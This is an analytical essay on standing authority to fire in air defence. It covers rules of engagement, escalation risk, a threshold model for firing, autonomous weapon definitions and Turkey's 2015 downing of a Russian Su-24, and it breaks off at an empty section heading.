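# Standing authority to fire: shootdowns with strategic consequences and what they imply for autonomous weapons

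## Rules of engagement and who may order fire

Standing authority to fire is permission to shoot that a government or senior commander gives in advance, for a pilot, a ship's captain or a missile crew to use whenever stated conditions hold. Suppose a fighter pilot is patrolling near a border when a military jet from the neighbouring country flies towards it at 900 km/h. The jet is 15 km from the border, so it will cross in one minute, and its crew has not answered the radio. Somebody has to decide within roughly that minute whether to shoot, and it could be the pilot, an air-defence commander on the ground, the defence minister or the head of government.

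Shooting down one jet is a tactical event, part of a particular engagement between units, but it may have effects at the strategic level, where governments set their aims and weigh how force will affect their relations with other states. This is why it matters who holds the authority to fire. A government can keep that authority and grant permission case by case, or delegate it in advance under set conditions. Its forces can also program the conditions into a machine, which then fires, or recommends firing, when its sensors register a match.

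### Hostile acts, hostile intent and self-defence

US joint doctrine, as quoted in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), defines rules of engagement as directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces will start or continue combat with other forces they meet. NATO's definition, as given in Doğru and Güçlüten's *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey* (2022), is looser and covers directives that mark the boundary of an operation and steer it. States classify their actual rules, which makes them hard to teach or compare. Four military lawyers and teachers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States therefore wrote an unclassified set that any country can use, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* by Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009).

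Rules of engagement are not themselves law. They may be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but they may not permit anything it forbids. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives as an early example the order ascribed to an American commander at Bunker Hill in 1775, not to shoot until the men could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. The order is also a fair example of standing authority, because it set one condition beforehand and left each man to judge whether it was met.

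A right of self-defence underlies the orders. It applies in response to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. Cole and colleagues distinguish four levels of self-defence: a person's own defence, the defence of a unit by its commander, the protection of people outside the force, and national self-defence. Governments keep the decision on national self-defence at the highest level. In unit self-defence, a captain facing an incoming missile does not normally need permission to fire, although some nations let higher authority limit even that right.

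The Standing Rules of Engagement for US forces, a 2005 instruction that the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form, make unit self-defence an obligation as well as a right. They also define the threats that justify it broadly. An imminent use of force need not be immediate, people at any level may judge whether it is imminent, and hostile intent includes a threat of force to impede the mission of US forces. Most European states base self-defence on their domestic law and tend to read it more narrowly, according to Gaston (2017). Two allied pilots watching the same jet may therefore have different authority to shoot at it. Gaston also found uncertainty among the allies in Afghanistan over the limits of hostile intent.

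The signs of hostile intent that Cole and colleagues list include aiming weapons, flying an attack profile, coming close enough to release weapons, illuminating a unit with radar, and ignoring queries. They also list ways for a crew to test an unknown craft's intent: calling it on the radio, changing course to see whether it follows, firing warning shots, or switching on the fire-control radar that guides the crew's own weapons. Radar illumination appears on both lists, so a crew that uses it to test an unknown aircraft's intent also gives the pilot a sign of hostile intent.

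Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units need not observe a hostile act or hostile intent before engaging it. They still have to establish that the aircraft belongs to that force.

### The parts of a rule

Cole and colleagues lay out their rules as a numbered menu with blanks for the drafter to fill. An imaginary state that wanted to cover the jet in the opening example might fill them like this:

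| Part of the rule | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target class | Military aircraft of the neighbouring state |
| Area | National airspace over the northern province |
| Warnings | Two radio calls on the international distress frequencies, with no turn away |
| Identification standard | Any two of: sight, transponder check, flight path traced back across the border |
| Level of authority | The pilot of the intercepting fighter |

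Small changes to the wording of a rule matter a good deal. One rule in the handbook permits deadly force against named units that enter a named area without permission. The next permits it against units that have entered and failed to leave after a warning, which may be the intruder's only chance to turn round.

The identification entry can be strict or loose. The strictest version requires someone to see the target, through binoculars if necessary. In the loosest, the drafter chooses how many means of identification are required and in what combination. These include an electronic query to the aircraft's transponder ("identification friend or foe"), thermal imaging, intercepted signals, data from other units, and the origin and behaviour of the radar track. Positive identification therefore means a judgement to a required degree of certainty, which need not involve seeing the target. Poland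 recently set a new standard for this entry.

The last line of the table matters most politically. A drafter can add a note that a named commander retains the rule, which means nobody may use it until that commander approves. But the approval can cover a single case, a period, an area or a whole mission, so the difference between retained and delegated authority is one of degree. For example, a minister who activates a retained rule along one stretch of border for a weekend has delegated the authority to use it there for that weekend.

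Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may never loosen them. In the US system, they must report when they tighten rules that the Secretary of Defense has approved, and one block of supplementary measures requires the Secretary's approval.

Drafters also have to decide what a commander may do when no rule covers an action. The Sanremo scheme is restrictive, so the commander has no authority to take that action except in self-defence. The US standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless someone has restricted it or reserved the authority to approve it.

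### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence reduces much of this to three weapons control states. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free reverses the burden of proof and endangers unidentified aircraft, such as an airliner with a dead transponder or a friendly jet off its route. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in every rule of engagement and weapon control procedure.

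The U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020) divides authority among several levels of command. An Army officer commands the missile battery, but an area air defence commander, who answers to the joint force commander, sets the rules of engagement for the theatre and usually keeps control of the firing. Orders can give one person the authority to identify a target and another the authority to engage it. When serious air threats are imminent, engagement authority may pass down to the leader of an Avenger team, which operates a vehicle armed with short-range missiles, but the commander who delegated the authority remains responsible for the shot.

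### Time and distance

The usual argument for delegating authority to fire is that there is no time to ask for permission. Simple arithmetic can test this. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 km a minute, so if radar operators first see it 45 km from the border, they have three minutes. If identifying it takes one minute, and giving two radio warnings and waiting to see whether it turns takes another, they have one minute left before it reaches the border.

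If the authority lies with the minister, a request has to go from the battery to a sector headquarters, then to the national air command, then to the minister's office. If each of those three steps takes thirty seconds and the answer takes another thirty, permission reaches the battery after two minutes, when the jet is already 15 km inside the country. These times are assumptions, and the call would be quicker with an open line to a minister at a desk and much slower if the minister were asleep.

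How strongly this supports standing authority depends on when the duty officer calls the minister. If the officer calls at first detection, while the crew is still identifying and warning the aircraft, the answer arrives with a minute to spare. But the minister must then decide before anyone has identified the aircraft, and while its pilot may still turn away. Retained authority can therefore be fast enough if the person who holds it is willing to decide with less information than the crew will have a minute later.

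Geography and speed change the result. A jet crossing a strip of territory 5 km wide is inside for twenty seconds. If the rules permit fire only within the border, even a pilot with full authority must finish identifying and warning the jet before it enters. A state can gain time by treating the approach as a threat, as Turkey did on its Syrian border. At sea, the law provides a small buffer because territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the coast, and the same jet takes roughly ninety seconds to cross them. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes five minutes to cover 15 km, which leaves ample time for the two-minute call if there is only one drone. Whether there is time to ask therefore depends on the target and the range at which it is detected, so a claim that there is none can be false.

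### What the law leaves open

Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial waters. Article 3 bars state aircraft, including military ones, from flying over another state's territory without its permission. It is harder to determine what a state may do to a military aircraft that enters anyway.

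After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, the parties to the Chicago Convention agreed in 1984 to add Article 3 bis. It obliges states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and lets them require an intruder to land at a designated airport. On Doğru and Güçlüten's reading, the ban is not absolute, and states may still use proportionate force against a real danger.

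No equivalent article covers military aircraft. Doğru and Güçlüten suggest that states did not want an international rule for their sovereign airspace, and they find that practice varies with the relations between the two countries and the type of aircraft. Governments have done nothing, sent a protest, escorted the intruder out, forced it to land, or shot it down. Doğru and Güçlüten regard it as generally accepted that a state should inform the crew, order them to leave or land, and fire only if they do not comply or if danger appears. In their view, no warning is necessary where hostile intent is clear and the threat is serious. This is their reading of custom, and no treaty sets it out. The United Nations Charter forbids force between states except in cases such as self-defence, but it does not specify how many warnings a state must give or how far an aircraft must intrude before the state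 may fire.

In practice, the defending state's own rules of engagement fill the gap. Each state writes its rules alone and keeps most of them secret, so a pilot who strays across the line usually does not know what conditions will lead the other side to shoot.

### Conditions in a machine

Under a delegated rule, a person still judges whether the conditions for firing hold, but an autonomous weapon system takes over that step. US Directive 3000.09, which sets review requirements for such weapons, defines one as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person switches the system on, its sensors measure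 things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and it fires when the measurements match a stored "target profile". The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where.

A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has chosen, and software that advises a human decision-maker. The US directive does not apply to mines. Under both definitions, a system is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. The weapon fires unless that operator intervenes, whereas a minister with retained authority must give approval before anyone fires.

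Most of the rule parts in the table are fairly easy to encode in a machine. The area becomes a set of coordinates, the target class a profile, the identification standard a threshold on sensor readings, and the level of authority the rank of whoever may switch the system on. Hostile intent is harder to encode because a target profile is a checklist, and Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist of indicators will settle intent conclusively. The US standing rules carry almost the same warning. This may hardly matter against an incoming missile, because speed and heading are nearly all there is to judge, and the ICRC reports that armed forces have mostly limited such systems to attacking missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. It matters more with a crewed jet a minute from the border, because the same speed, heading and silence fit an attack run, a navigation error and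 a broken radio.

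## Why a tactical decision can start a strategic crisis

### Krulak's corporal

In January 1999 General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, gave the name "strategic corporal" to a junior leader whose choices have effects far above his rank. *The strategic corporal* (Krulak, 1999) follows a fictional squad leader, Corporal Hernandez, who is delivering aid in a failed and hungry central African state while peacekeeping and fighting continue elsewhere in the city. As the U.S. Naval Institute's *Marine Corps Needs Enlisted Warrior Scholars* retells it, Hernandez has to keep rival factions apart, manage violent protests, and decide whether to send a rescue team after someone shoots down an aid helicopter. Krulak called this the "three block war" because marines might face every kind of task within a few hours and three adjoining city blocks.

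Krulak thought that what such a corporal did might decide the outcome of a whole operation. In a passage reproduced in *The Strategic Corporal Revisited* (Lovell and Baker, 2017), he wrote that the individual marine would often be "the most conspicuous symbol of American foreign policy". The corporal's decision could have strategic effects because reporters would film it and the public would judge it. An air-defence shot can have such effects more directly. If a pilot shoots down a foreign jet, the other government soon knows that it has lost an aircraft, whether or not anyone filmed the shot, and it has armed forces it can use to respond.

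Krulak wanted to make better corporals by building character around the Corps' values, continuing their professional education, and giving them examples of good leadership to follow (Modern War Institute, *Krulak Revisited*). According to Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018), the Corps lengthened recruit training by ten days and added a 54-hour test with little food or sleep. Krulak's follow-up article in May 1999, *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking*, described a simulator in which a squad leader makes 15 to 30 life-or-death decisions in 30 to 45 minutes. At first, instructors were to count any timely decision as right and discuss its merits only later. He also wanted commanders to back subordinates who made poor tactical decisions, and he warned against micromanagement.

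He admitted the paradox that the least experienced leaders would face the hardest decisions. *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare*, by Marine Lieutenant Colonel Kennedy, argued that the Corps recruited and trained its corporals too poorly for this role.

Many senior officers drew the opposite lesson from the phrase and tightened control. *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (Feltey, 2015) traces this change through military doctrine. A 2004 British publication, for instance, warned that a corporal's remarks might force ministers to make statements, and that leaders might then want to direct the lowest level themselves. Feltey, a US Army officer, considers the fear misplaced. He examined four crimes by American soldiers, from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam to the Panjwai killings in Afghanistan, and concluded that tactical incidents alone do not change how a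 war ends.

Feltey's cases are some way from the jet at the border. They were crimes, committed in wars already under way, and his test was whether the war's outcome changed. A pilot with standing authority may obey every order, and the harm at issue is a crisis that would not otherwise have begun. Lovell and Baker's book comes closer when it warns that giving autonomous units tactical nuclear weapons risks unintended escalation, though it adds that this was far from Krulak's purpose. (So, presumably, was the armed robot that Hilliker (2010), in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, called "a new breed of corporal".)

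### How leaders lose control

*Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) divides a crisis into three levels of interaction: between national leaders, between major military commands, and between the forces on the scene. The levels become "decoupled" when commanders make operational decisions that differ from those national leaders would have made to suit their political aims.

Bouchard names seven possible causes: communication problems, impaired decision-making at the top, a fast tactical pace, ambiguous orders, orders that do not fit the tactical situation, poor guidance in the standing instructions leaders use for indirect control, and deliberate disobedience. Only disobedience is necessarily the subordinate's fault. A captain may follow the rules of engagement exactly and still do something the president would have forbidden, if whoever wrote the rules did not foresee the situation.

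One of Bouchard's cases, the Tonkin Gulf incident of 1964, shows how such a crisis builds and why control from the capital does not reliably prevent one. The US destroyer Maddox was collecting intelligence off North Vietnam. South Vietnamese boats had raided two islands near its route about a day and a half before it arrived there, as part of a covert programme that the United States supported. The Americans ran the patrol and the raids as separate programmes, but North Vietnam had no reason to see them as separate.

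On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats approached the Maddox at high speed, 28 miles from the coast. The ship fired first, on the principle that hostile intent justifies self-defence. It began with three warning shots and, three minutes later, fired on the boats at a range of 9,000 yards (about 8 km). The boats launched four torpedoes, all of which missed.

No large crisis followed at once. US leaders thought a local North Vietnamese commander might have attacked without orders, and President Lyndon Johnson ruled out reprisals. That doubt helped to contain the incident. A government that openly gives its pilots standing authority loses some of this protection, because it cannot easily disown a shot that its rules permitted.

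The admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet then sent the Maddox back on his own authority. In Washington, a lieutenant commander on duty drafted the same order before briefing the president, who approved it immediately. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack, which historians now believe never happened. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress authorised him to use force in the region. Johnson made the most important decisions himself, but he approved the Maddox's return with little deliberation and ordered the air strikes because of a false report.

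### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. The patrol near the raided islands is a plausible example, because officials meant it as routine intelligence work. Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction, such as a misread radar track or a missile that launches by itself.

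The political scientist Barry Posen applied the idea to nuclear war in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), warning that a large conventional war could pressure leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. He examined the far north of Europe, where NATO forces fighting the Soviet navy might also threaten the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. NATO commanders could regard this as ordinary naval warfare while Soviet leaders saw an attack on their nuclear deterrent.

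The two sides can also see the shootdown of a single aircraft differently. The pilot who fires sees the shot as enforcing a border. The other government may see it as the killing of its airmen, perhaps on what it considers its own side of the border, or as the start of something larger. An essay on The Forge, an Australian military education site, cites the strategist Richard Smoke's view that escalation depends less on the size of an act than on whether it crosses a limit that both sides recognise. If two air forces have intercepted each other's aircraft for years without firing, the first shot crosses such a limit even if it destroys only one jet.

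Accidents can also lead to deliberate retaliation, because the injured side may not believe they were accidents. When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US government called it a mistake, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate.

A shot by a pilot can start a crisis, but whether it becomes a war usually depends on what governments do over the following hours and days. The typical results of a bad shot are retaliation, sanctions or the loss of the other state's cooperation, along with a small added risk of something much worse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The political scientist Robert Jervis defines an inadvertent war more broadly, as one that states could have avoided without giving up their core values, which may include wars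 that leaders knowingly ordered.

### A threshold for firing

Rules of engagement that are too loose may lead a unit to provoke the adversary, and rules that are too tight may leave the unit exposed to attack. Loosening a rule to protect the crew raises the risk of provocation, so whoever writes the rules has to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other. The political scientist Scott Sagan discussed this problem in a 1991 article on rules of engagement.

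A small model makes the trade-off explicit. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that an approaching contact is hostile, *L* the loss from wrongly holding fire, and *C* the cost of wrongly firing. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pL*, since it does harm only if the contact is hostile. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It makes sense to fire when

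*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose everyone agrees on *L* = 9. A local commander, thinking mostly of the ship or battery, puts the harm of a wrongful shot at 1 and should fire whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. The capital, which has to deal with the other government afterwards, puts the same harm at 36 and would fire only if *p* were above 36/(36 + 9) = 0.80. If the radar picture suggests an even chance that the contact is hostile, the commander would fire and the capital would not, although they have the same information and reason in the same way.

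There may also be a cost to firing at the right target. Call this crisis cost *K*. It covers the retaliation, broken agreements and added risk of war that follow even when the aircraft really was violating the border. *C* is then the extra cost of having hit the wrong one. The condition becomes

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *K*, or *p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*C* + *L*).

| Who decides | *L* | *C* | *K* | Fire if *p* is above |
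|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local commander | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Capital, no crisis cost | 9 | 36 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Capital, moderate crisis cost | 9 | 36 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Capital, high crisis cost | 9 | 36 | 12 | 1.07 (never) |

In the last row, the required probability exceeds 1, so no amount of certainty justifies the shot. When *p* is 1, the term for mistaken identity disappears and the condition reduces to *L* > *K*. With *K* at 12 and *L* at 9, even a crew that has identified the intruder perfectly makes its country worse off by 3 when it fires.

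This separates two kinds of mistake. A mistake of identification is an error about *p*, as when a crew takes an airliner for a fighter, and any escalation that follows is accidental. A mistake of valuation is an error about *L*, *C* or *K*. The crew knows what it is shooting at, but whoever fired or wrote the rule misjudged the consequences of firing, and the escalation is inadvertent. Turkey's downing of a Russian Su-24 in 2015 looks like a mistake of valuation. Better radar, transponders and training in aircraft recognition reduce mistakes of identification but not mistakes of valuation. They may make mistakes of valuation more likely, because a crew that is sure of its target has one less reason to hesitate.

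Much depends on how a rule defines "hostile". If a missile is heading for a ship with 200 people aboard, *L* is enormous, and hardly any harm from a crisis could outweigh it. If a jet is cutting across a corner of territory and will be gone in twenty seconds, *L* may be little more than embarrassment. Both can count as hostile under a rule that mentions only the border.

A well-drafted rule can narrow the gap between commander and capital. In the second row of the table, the capital could set an identification standard that crews meet only when *p* is at least 0.80. A commander who follows it acts on the capital's values without having to share them. Krulak's character training might also help, but even a decisive and honourable pilot has no way of knowing that the two governments are close to signing a gas contract.

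*K* is harder to write into a rule because it changes. It may be low in June and high in October, when the neighbour has moved troops to the border or the two presidents are about to meet. A rule drafted in June reflects June's estimate until somebody revises it, whereas a minister telephoned in October can use a current one. The minister may still be wrong, since *K* depends largely on how a foreign leader will react, and a government that misjudges this will make the same mistake whether it delegates the decision to fire or makes it itself.

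### The case for delegation

Krulak argued for delegation on the grounds of speed. He drew partly on the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side disrupts the other. Krulak also asserted that leaders have lost more battles by failing to decide than by deciding badly, but he offered no count. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that the alternative, close oversight by senior commanders, reduced subordinates' initiative in recent counterinsurgency campaigns, with poor results.

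These arguments are about fighting and apply only partly to a crisis. They hold for the ship with a missile approaching, where delay means losing the ship. They are weaker for a lone jet at the border, because a government trying to avoid war gains little from disrupting the other side's decisions. It usually wants the foreign leadership to have time to notice what is happening and call its pilot back.

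The risk of communications failure is a stronger argument for standing authority. If only the minister may authorise fire, an enemy can disarm every battery that depends on that authorisation by jamming the radio link or destroying the headquarters, and so has a reason to attack the link first. Standing authority removes that incentive. The United States accepted this reasoning even for nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use them if an attack cut them off from Washington. A government can limit the risk of standing authority by passing it to the battery only when the link is down and an attack is under way. The weakness is that the battery's crew cannot easily tell whether the link has failed by accident or been cut by an enemy.

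Delegation may also deter, so it can make sense to authorise a shot that would be a mistake if considered alone. In the last row of the table, a minister who must approve each shot will hold fire, because the loss is 12 if the pilot fires and 9 if not. The neighbour can work this out too and may send its jets across at will. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a way out, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that cannot credibly threaten to choose a disastrous war can still credibly create a risk of one by giving up full control over the outcome, as it does when it gives pilots standing authority to fire.

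Even a small risk of a shootdown can deter intrusions. If the neighbour gains 1 unit from each successful intrusion and loses 12 when a jet is shot down, it should stay away once it thinks the chance of a shootdown is above 1 in 13, or about 8%.

Suppose a defending state faces ten real intrusions a year. Under retained authority, the minister holds fire every time and the country suffers 90 units of harm, or 9 per intrusion. Under delegated authority, the pilots always fire, and each shot does the country 12 units of harm. Delegation is better if it reduces the intrusions to seven or fewer, since seven shots do 84 units of harm. So a rule that deters three intrusions in ten is worth having, even though each shot does more harm than holding fire would.

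### Deterrence when the rule is secret or disbelieved

All of this requires the neighbour to know about the rule. If the government keeps it secret, nothing deters the ten intrusions, the pilots fire ten times, and the total loss is 120 instead of 90. In practice the first shot would reveal the rule and might deter later flights, but the crisis that the threat was supposed to prevent would already have started. Eisenhower's instructions had the same limitation. They could help US forces retaliate after an attack on Washington, but because the US government kept them secret for decades, they could deter Soviet leaders only to the extent that those leaders guessed at them.

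States have a reason to keep their conditions for firing secret, since an intruder who knows them exactly can fly right up to the limit. A government can instead announce that its pilots have authority to fire but keep the details classified. The announcement deters intruders, and the secrecy leaves them unsure when pilots will fire. This broadly fits Schelling's argument, but it does much less to protect a pilot who is lost.

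Disbelief is harder to overcome. The neighbour may have crossed the border many times without drawing fire and conclude that the announcement was for show. Standing authority is also a weaker commitment than it sounds, because the minister can withdraw it with one telephone call, and the neighbour may expect this to happen as soon as a crisis threatens. To make the commitment convincing, a government has to act in ways the other side can observe, for example by firing at an uncrewed intruder first, or by issuing the same public warning each time and following it with the same response. Doing so also makes it more embarrassing to back down, so the government may shoot when it would rather not.

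Even a rule that everyone knows and believes can deter only deliberate intruders. If eight of the ten intrusions are navigation errors, the rule can prevent at most two. Shooting at the other eight then does a total harm of 96, more than the 90 the country would have suffered by doing nothing. The gap is probably larger, because a lost pilot who turns round does less harm than a deliberate intruder, which puts the harm from doing nothing below 90.

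## Turkey's downing of a Russian Su-24 in 2015

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 attack jet at the border between Turkey and Syria. No NATO country had destroyed a Russian or Soviet warplane since the Korean War. If the shot simply followed rules Turkey had announced three years earlier, as its government said, the case is a clear example of standing authority to fire. But Turkish officials and officers have given contradictory accounts of who held that authority, and in one of them the pilot had no standing authority to fire on Russian aircraft.

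### From a Turkish loss to a Turkish rule

On 22 June 2012 Syrian anti-aircraft fire brought down a Turkish RF-4E reconnaissance jet off the Syrian coast and killed its two crew. Syria said the jet had been in its airspace, and Turkey said it had been over international waters. Four days later Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, told parliament that "a short-term border violation can never be a pretext for an attack", as Aviation Week's *Turkey issues border warning to Syria* reported. He also announced that Turkey had changed its rules of engagement on the Syrian border. Turkish forces would now treat as a target every military element that approached from Syria "representing a security risk and danger", as quoted in Reuters' *TURKEY* (2012).

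That last phrase leaves room for judgement, but others often left it out when describing the rule. By March 2014 the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2014) was writing that the rules covered all Syrian units near the border, even those that never crossed it. The directive is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which version the pilots received.

Doğru and Güçlüten have pieced together some of that directive, known as MY 228-3(A), from press reports and Turkish legal writing. The unit that detects a violation radios the intruder and informs the high command at the same time. If the intruder stays, fighters intercept it, and if it still does not leave, they may shoot it down. In March 2013 a circular from the prime minister's office added the principle that any military element approaching from Syria counted as a threat. The government also gave lower levels the authority to apply the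 rules, without declaring a state of alert. Doğru and Güçlüten infer that Turkish forces could now fire without warning, though Turkey reported giving warnings before each later shootdown.

The first came on 16 September 2013, when an F-16 destroyed a Syrian Mi-17 helicopter. According to Naharnet's *Turkey Downs Syrian Helicopter*, Turkish radar detected it 26 nautical miles from the border, and controllers warned it until it was 5 nautical miles away. A helicopter flying at 240 km/h needs about twelve minutes to reach the border from 26 nautical miles away, so its speed gave little reason to leave the decision to the pilot. Erdoğan defended the shootdown the next day and said the government had authorised its forces "in certain areas", Rappler reported.

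In March 2014 two Syrian MiG-23s approached the border. Controllers warned them four times, and one turned back. A Turkish F-16 hit the other within about a minute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey shoots down Syrian regime plane, PM announces at election rally*, and President Abdullah Gül telephoned the chief of the general staff to congratulate him. Turkish jets fired at another Syrian helicopter in May 2015, according to Daily Sabah, and shot down a small drone of unknown nationality on 16 October.

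Syria's government was fighting a civil war and had little to retaliate with, so Turkey's crisis cost in the threshold model was close to zero. Over three years of dealing with a weak neighbour, Turkish leaders had learned that enforcing the rule had few consequences for them and was popular at home.

### Extending the rule to Russia

Russia began bombing Syrian rebels on 30 September 2015. At 12:08 on 3 October, one of its fighters crossed into Hatay, the Turkish province that juts south into Syria, and left after two F-16s intercepted it, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Violation of Turkish Airspace* (2015). A second violation followed the next day. According to NATO's statement, reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Allies Respond to Russia’s Violations of Turkish and NATO Airspace* (2015), the Turkish fighters followed ordinary NATO practice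 by closing in to identify the intruder, which then left.

During one of these encounters, a Russian Su-30 locked its fire-control radar onto the Turkish F-16s for more than five minutes, according to Justin Bronk in RUSI's *Of Falcons and Fencers*. Cole and colleagues list radar illumination as a sign of hostile intent. The Turkish pilots therefore had a stronger claim to self-defence in October, when they held fire, than anyone had in November. Russia blamed bad weather and inexperience, but Bronk found it hard to believe that trained combat pilots would keep making such a basic navigational error.

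Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu responded publicly on 5 October, saying the rules applied to aircraft from Syria, Russia or anywhere else, "even if it's a bird flying over the border", as quoted in International Crisis Group's *An Alarming New Escalation in the Syria War* (2015). On 10 October he signed a written directive extending the rules of engagement from Syrian planes to all intrusions. In an interview the following summer, which *Former Turkey PM confirms to have given order for downing Russian jet* (2016) relays from a Turkish newspaper, Davutoğlu explained that a Turkish prime minister gives the general staff its rules of engagement in such a directive.

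Turkish and Russian officials also discussed the rules and the violations five times between 3 and 15 October. The Turkish Embassy in Tokyo's *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* (2015) adds that Turkey's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and told him that Turkish pilots had "standing orders" to shoot down any military aircraft violating the border from Syria, whatever its nationality.

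So the rule was not secret, and if Russia's commanders ignored it, the more likely reason is that they did not believe Turkey would enforce it. They had some grounds for doubt, because Turkey had fired on Syrian aircraft but had only escorted Russian ones out. Bronk thought Russia was counting on Turkey and NATO not to risk escalation. Sinan Ülgen, a former Turkish diplomat quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Crisis over 17 seconds* (2015), believed the Russians had been testing Turkey's responses.

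The two governments were also quarrelling over Russia's bombing of Syrian Turkmen villages. The Turkmens are a Turkish-speaking ethnic group, and Turkey armed their militia. Turkey summoned the Russian ambassador again on 19 November and complained to the United Nations two days later in its *Letter dated 21 November 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Turkey* (UN Security Council, 2015).

### The seventeen seconds

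Turkey gave its account of the 24 November shootdown in a letter to the Security Council and in statements by its embassies. It said radar operators saw two aircraft of unknown nationality near Yayladağı, in Hatay, and warned them ten times in five minutes to turn south. The jets kept coming at 19,000 feet (about 5,800 metres) and entered Turkish airspace at 09:24:05 for 17 seconds. One left, and a patrolling F-16 fired at the other, which crashed in Syria.

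Russia's defence ministry said the jet had stayed inside Syria throughout and had received no warning, and Vladimir Putin said it was 1 km from the border. Early Russian statements suggested that the jet had been hit by fire from the ground, which Bronk considered almost impossible at that height. Sessa-Hawkins (2015) reported in *Surviving Russian pilot claims he was not in Turkish airspace* that Konstantin Murakhtin, the airman who survived, also denied the violation and the warnings.

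The evidence favours Turkey's claim that the aircraft crossed into its airspace. The United States said it had confirmed the violation independently, and NATO's secretary general said that allies' information matched Turkey's. Both sides may be telling the truth about the warnings. Turkey released a recording in which a voice tells the aircraft, in English, to change heading. *Turkey releases audio of moment F16 pilots warned Russian warplane* (Withnall, 2015) reports that, according to Turkey, the message went out every 30 seconds. But the controllers were using the international emergency channel, which a Su-24M's standard radio cannot monitor without optional equipment. If this aircraft lacked that equipment, as it may have, the crew could not have heard the warnings, and the controllers could have mistaken their silence for a refusal to comply.

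Turkey's distances have caused more trouble. As quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Two Russian warplanes violated Turkish airspace for 17 seconds*, the letter gives both 1.36 miles and 1.15 miles as depths, and the only "length" in it is the 17 seconds. In the Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*, the depth is 1.15 miles and the length is 1.36. A blog at the University of Plymouth reads the figures the other way round, with 1.15 as the length, and treats them as nautical miles. Dividing each possible length by 17 seconds gives these speeds:

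| Distance flown in 17 seconds | If statute miles | If nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 miles | about 390 km/h | about 450 km/h |
| 1.36 miles | about 460 km/h | about 530 km/h |

All four speeds are slow for a Su-24, a supersonic bomber that at 900 km/h would cover 1.15 statute miles in a little over seven seconds. The low speeds could suggest that Turkey invented the crossing or overstated its duration, but only if the figure used to calculate them is the distance flown rather than the depth of the incursion. The jets were flying east to west across a narrow tip of Turkish land, so how far north of the tip they passed has no bearing on their speed. If the letter's wording is right and both figures are depths, perhaps one for each aircraft, then Turkey gave no distance from which to calculate a speed.

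Another detail in the embassy's statement suggests careless drafting. It puts the two jets 5 miles apart, one behind the other, but gives a single interval of 17 seconds for both. At 900 km/h, the second jet would reach any given point 32 seconds after the first, and at a lower speed the gap would be longer. If they flew the same track, 17 seconds could be the time one jet spent in Turkey, or the time each spent there separately, but they could not both have crossed within the same 17 seconds.

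Analysts later estimated that the F-16 fired a radar-guided missile from 14 to 19 km away. At an average speed of very roughly 1 km a second, the missile would have taken 14 to 19 seconds to arrive. Turkey's embassy in Washington insisted that the Su-24 was still in Turkish airspace when the missile struck. By these figures, that could be true only if the pilot fired before the jet crossed the border or within three seconds afterward. If he fired later, the missile hit the jet when it was already back over Syria, which is where an American official, relying on the jet's heat signature, said it was hit.

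In either case, whoever decided to fire did so in the five minutes before the 17 seconds, while controllers were still sending warnings. That was enough time to telephone a general, and probably a minister.

### Whose aircraft it was

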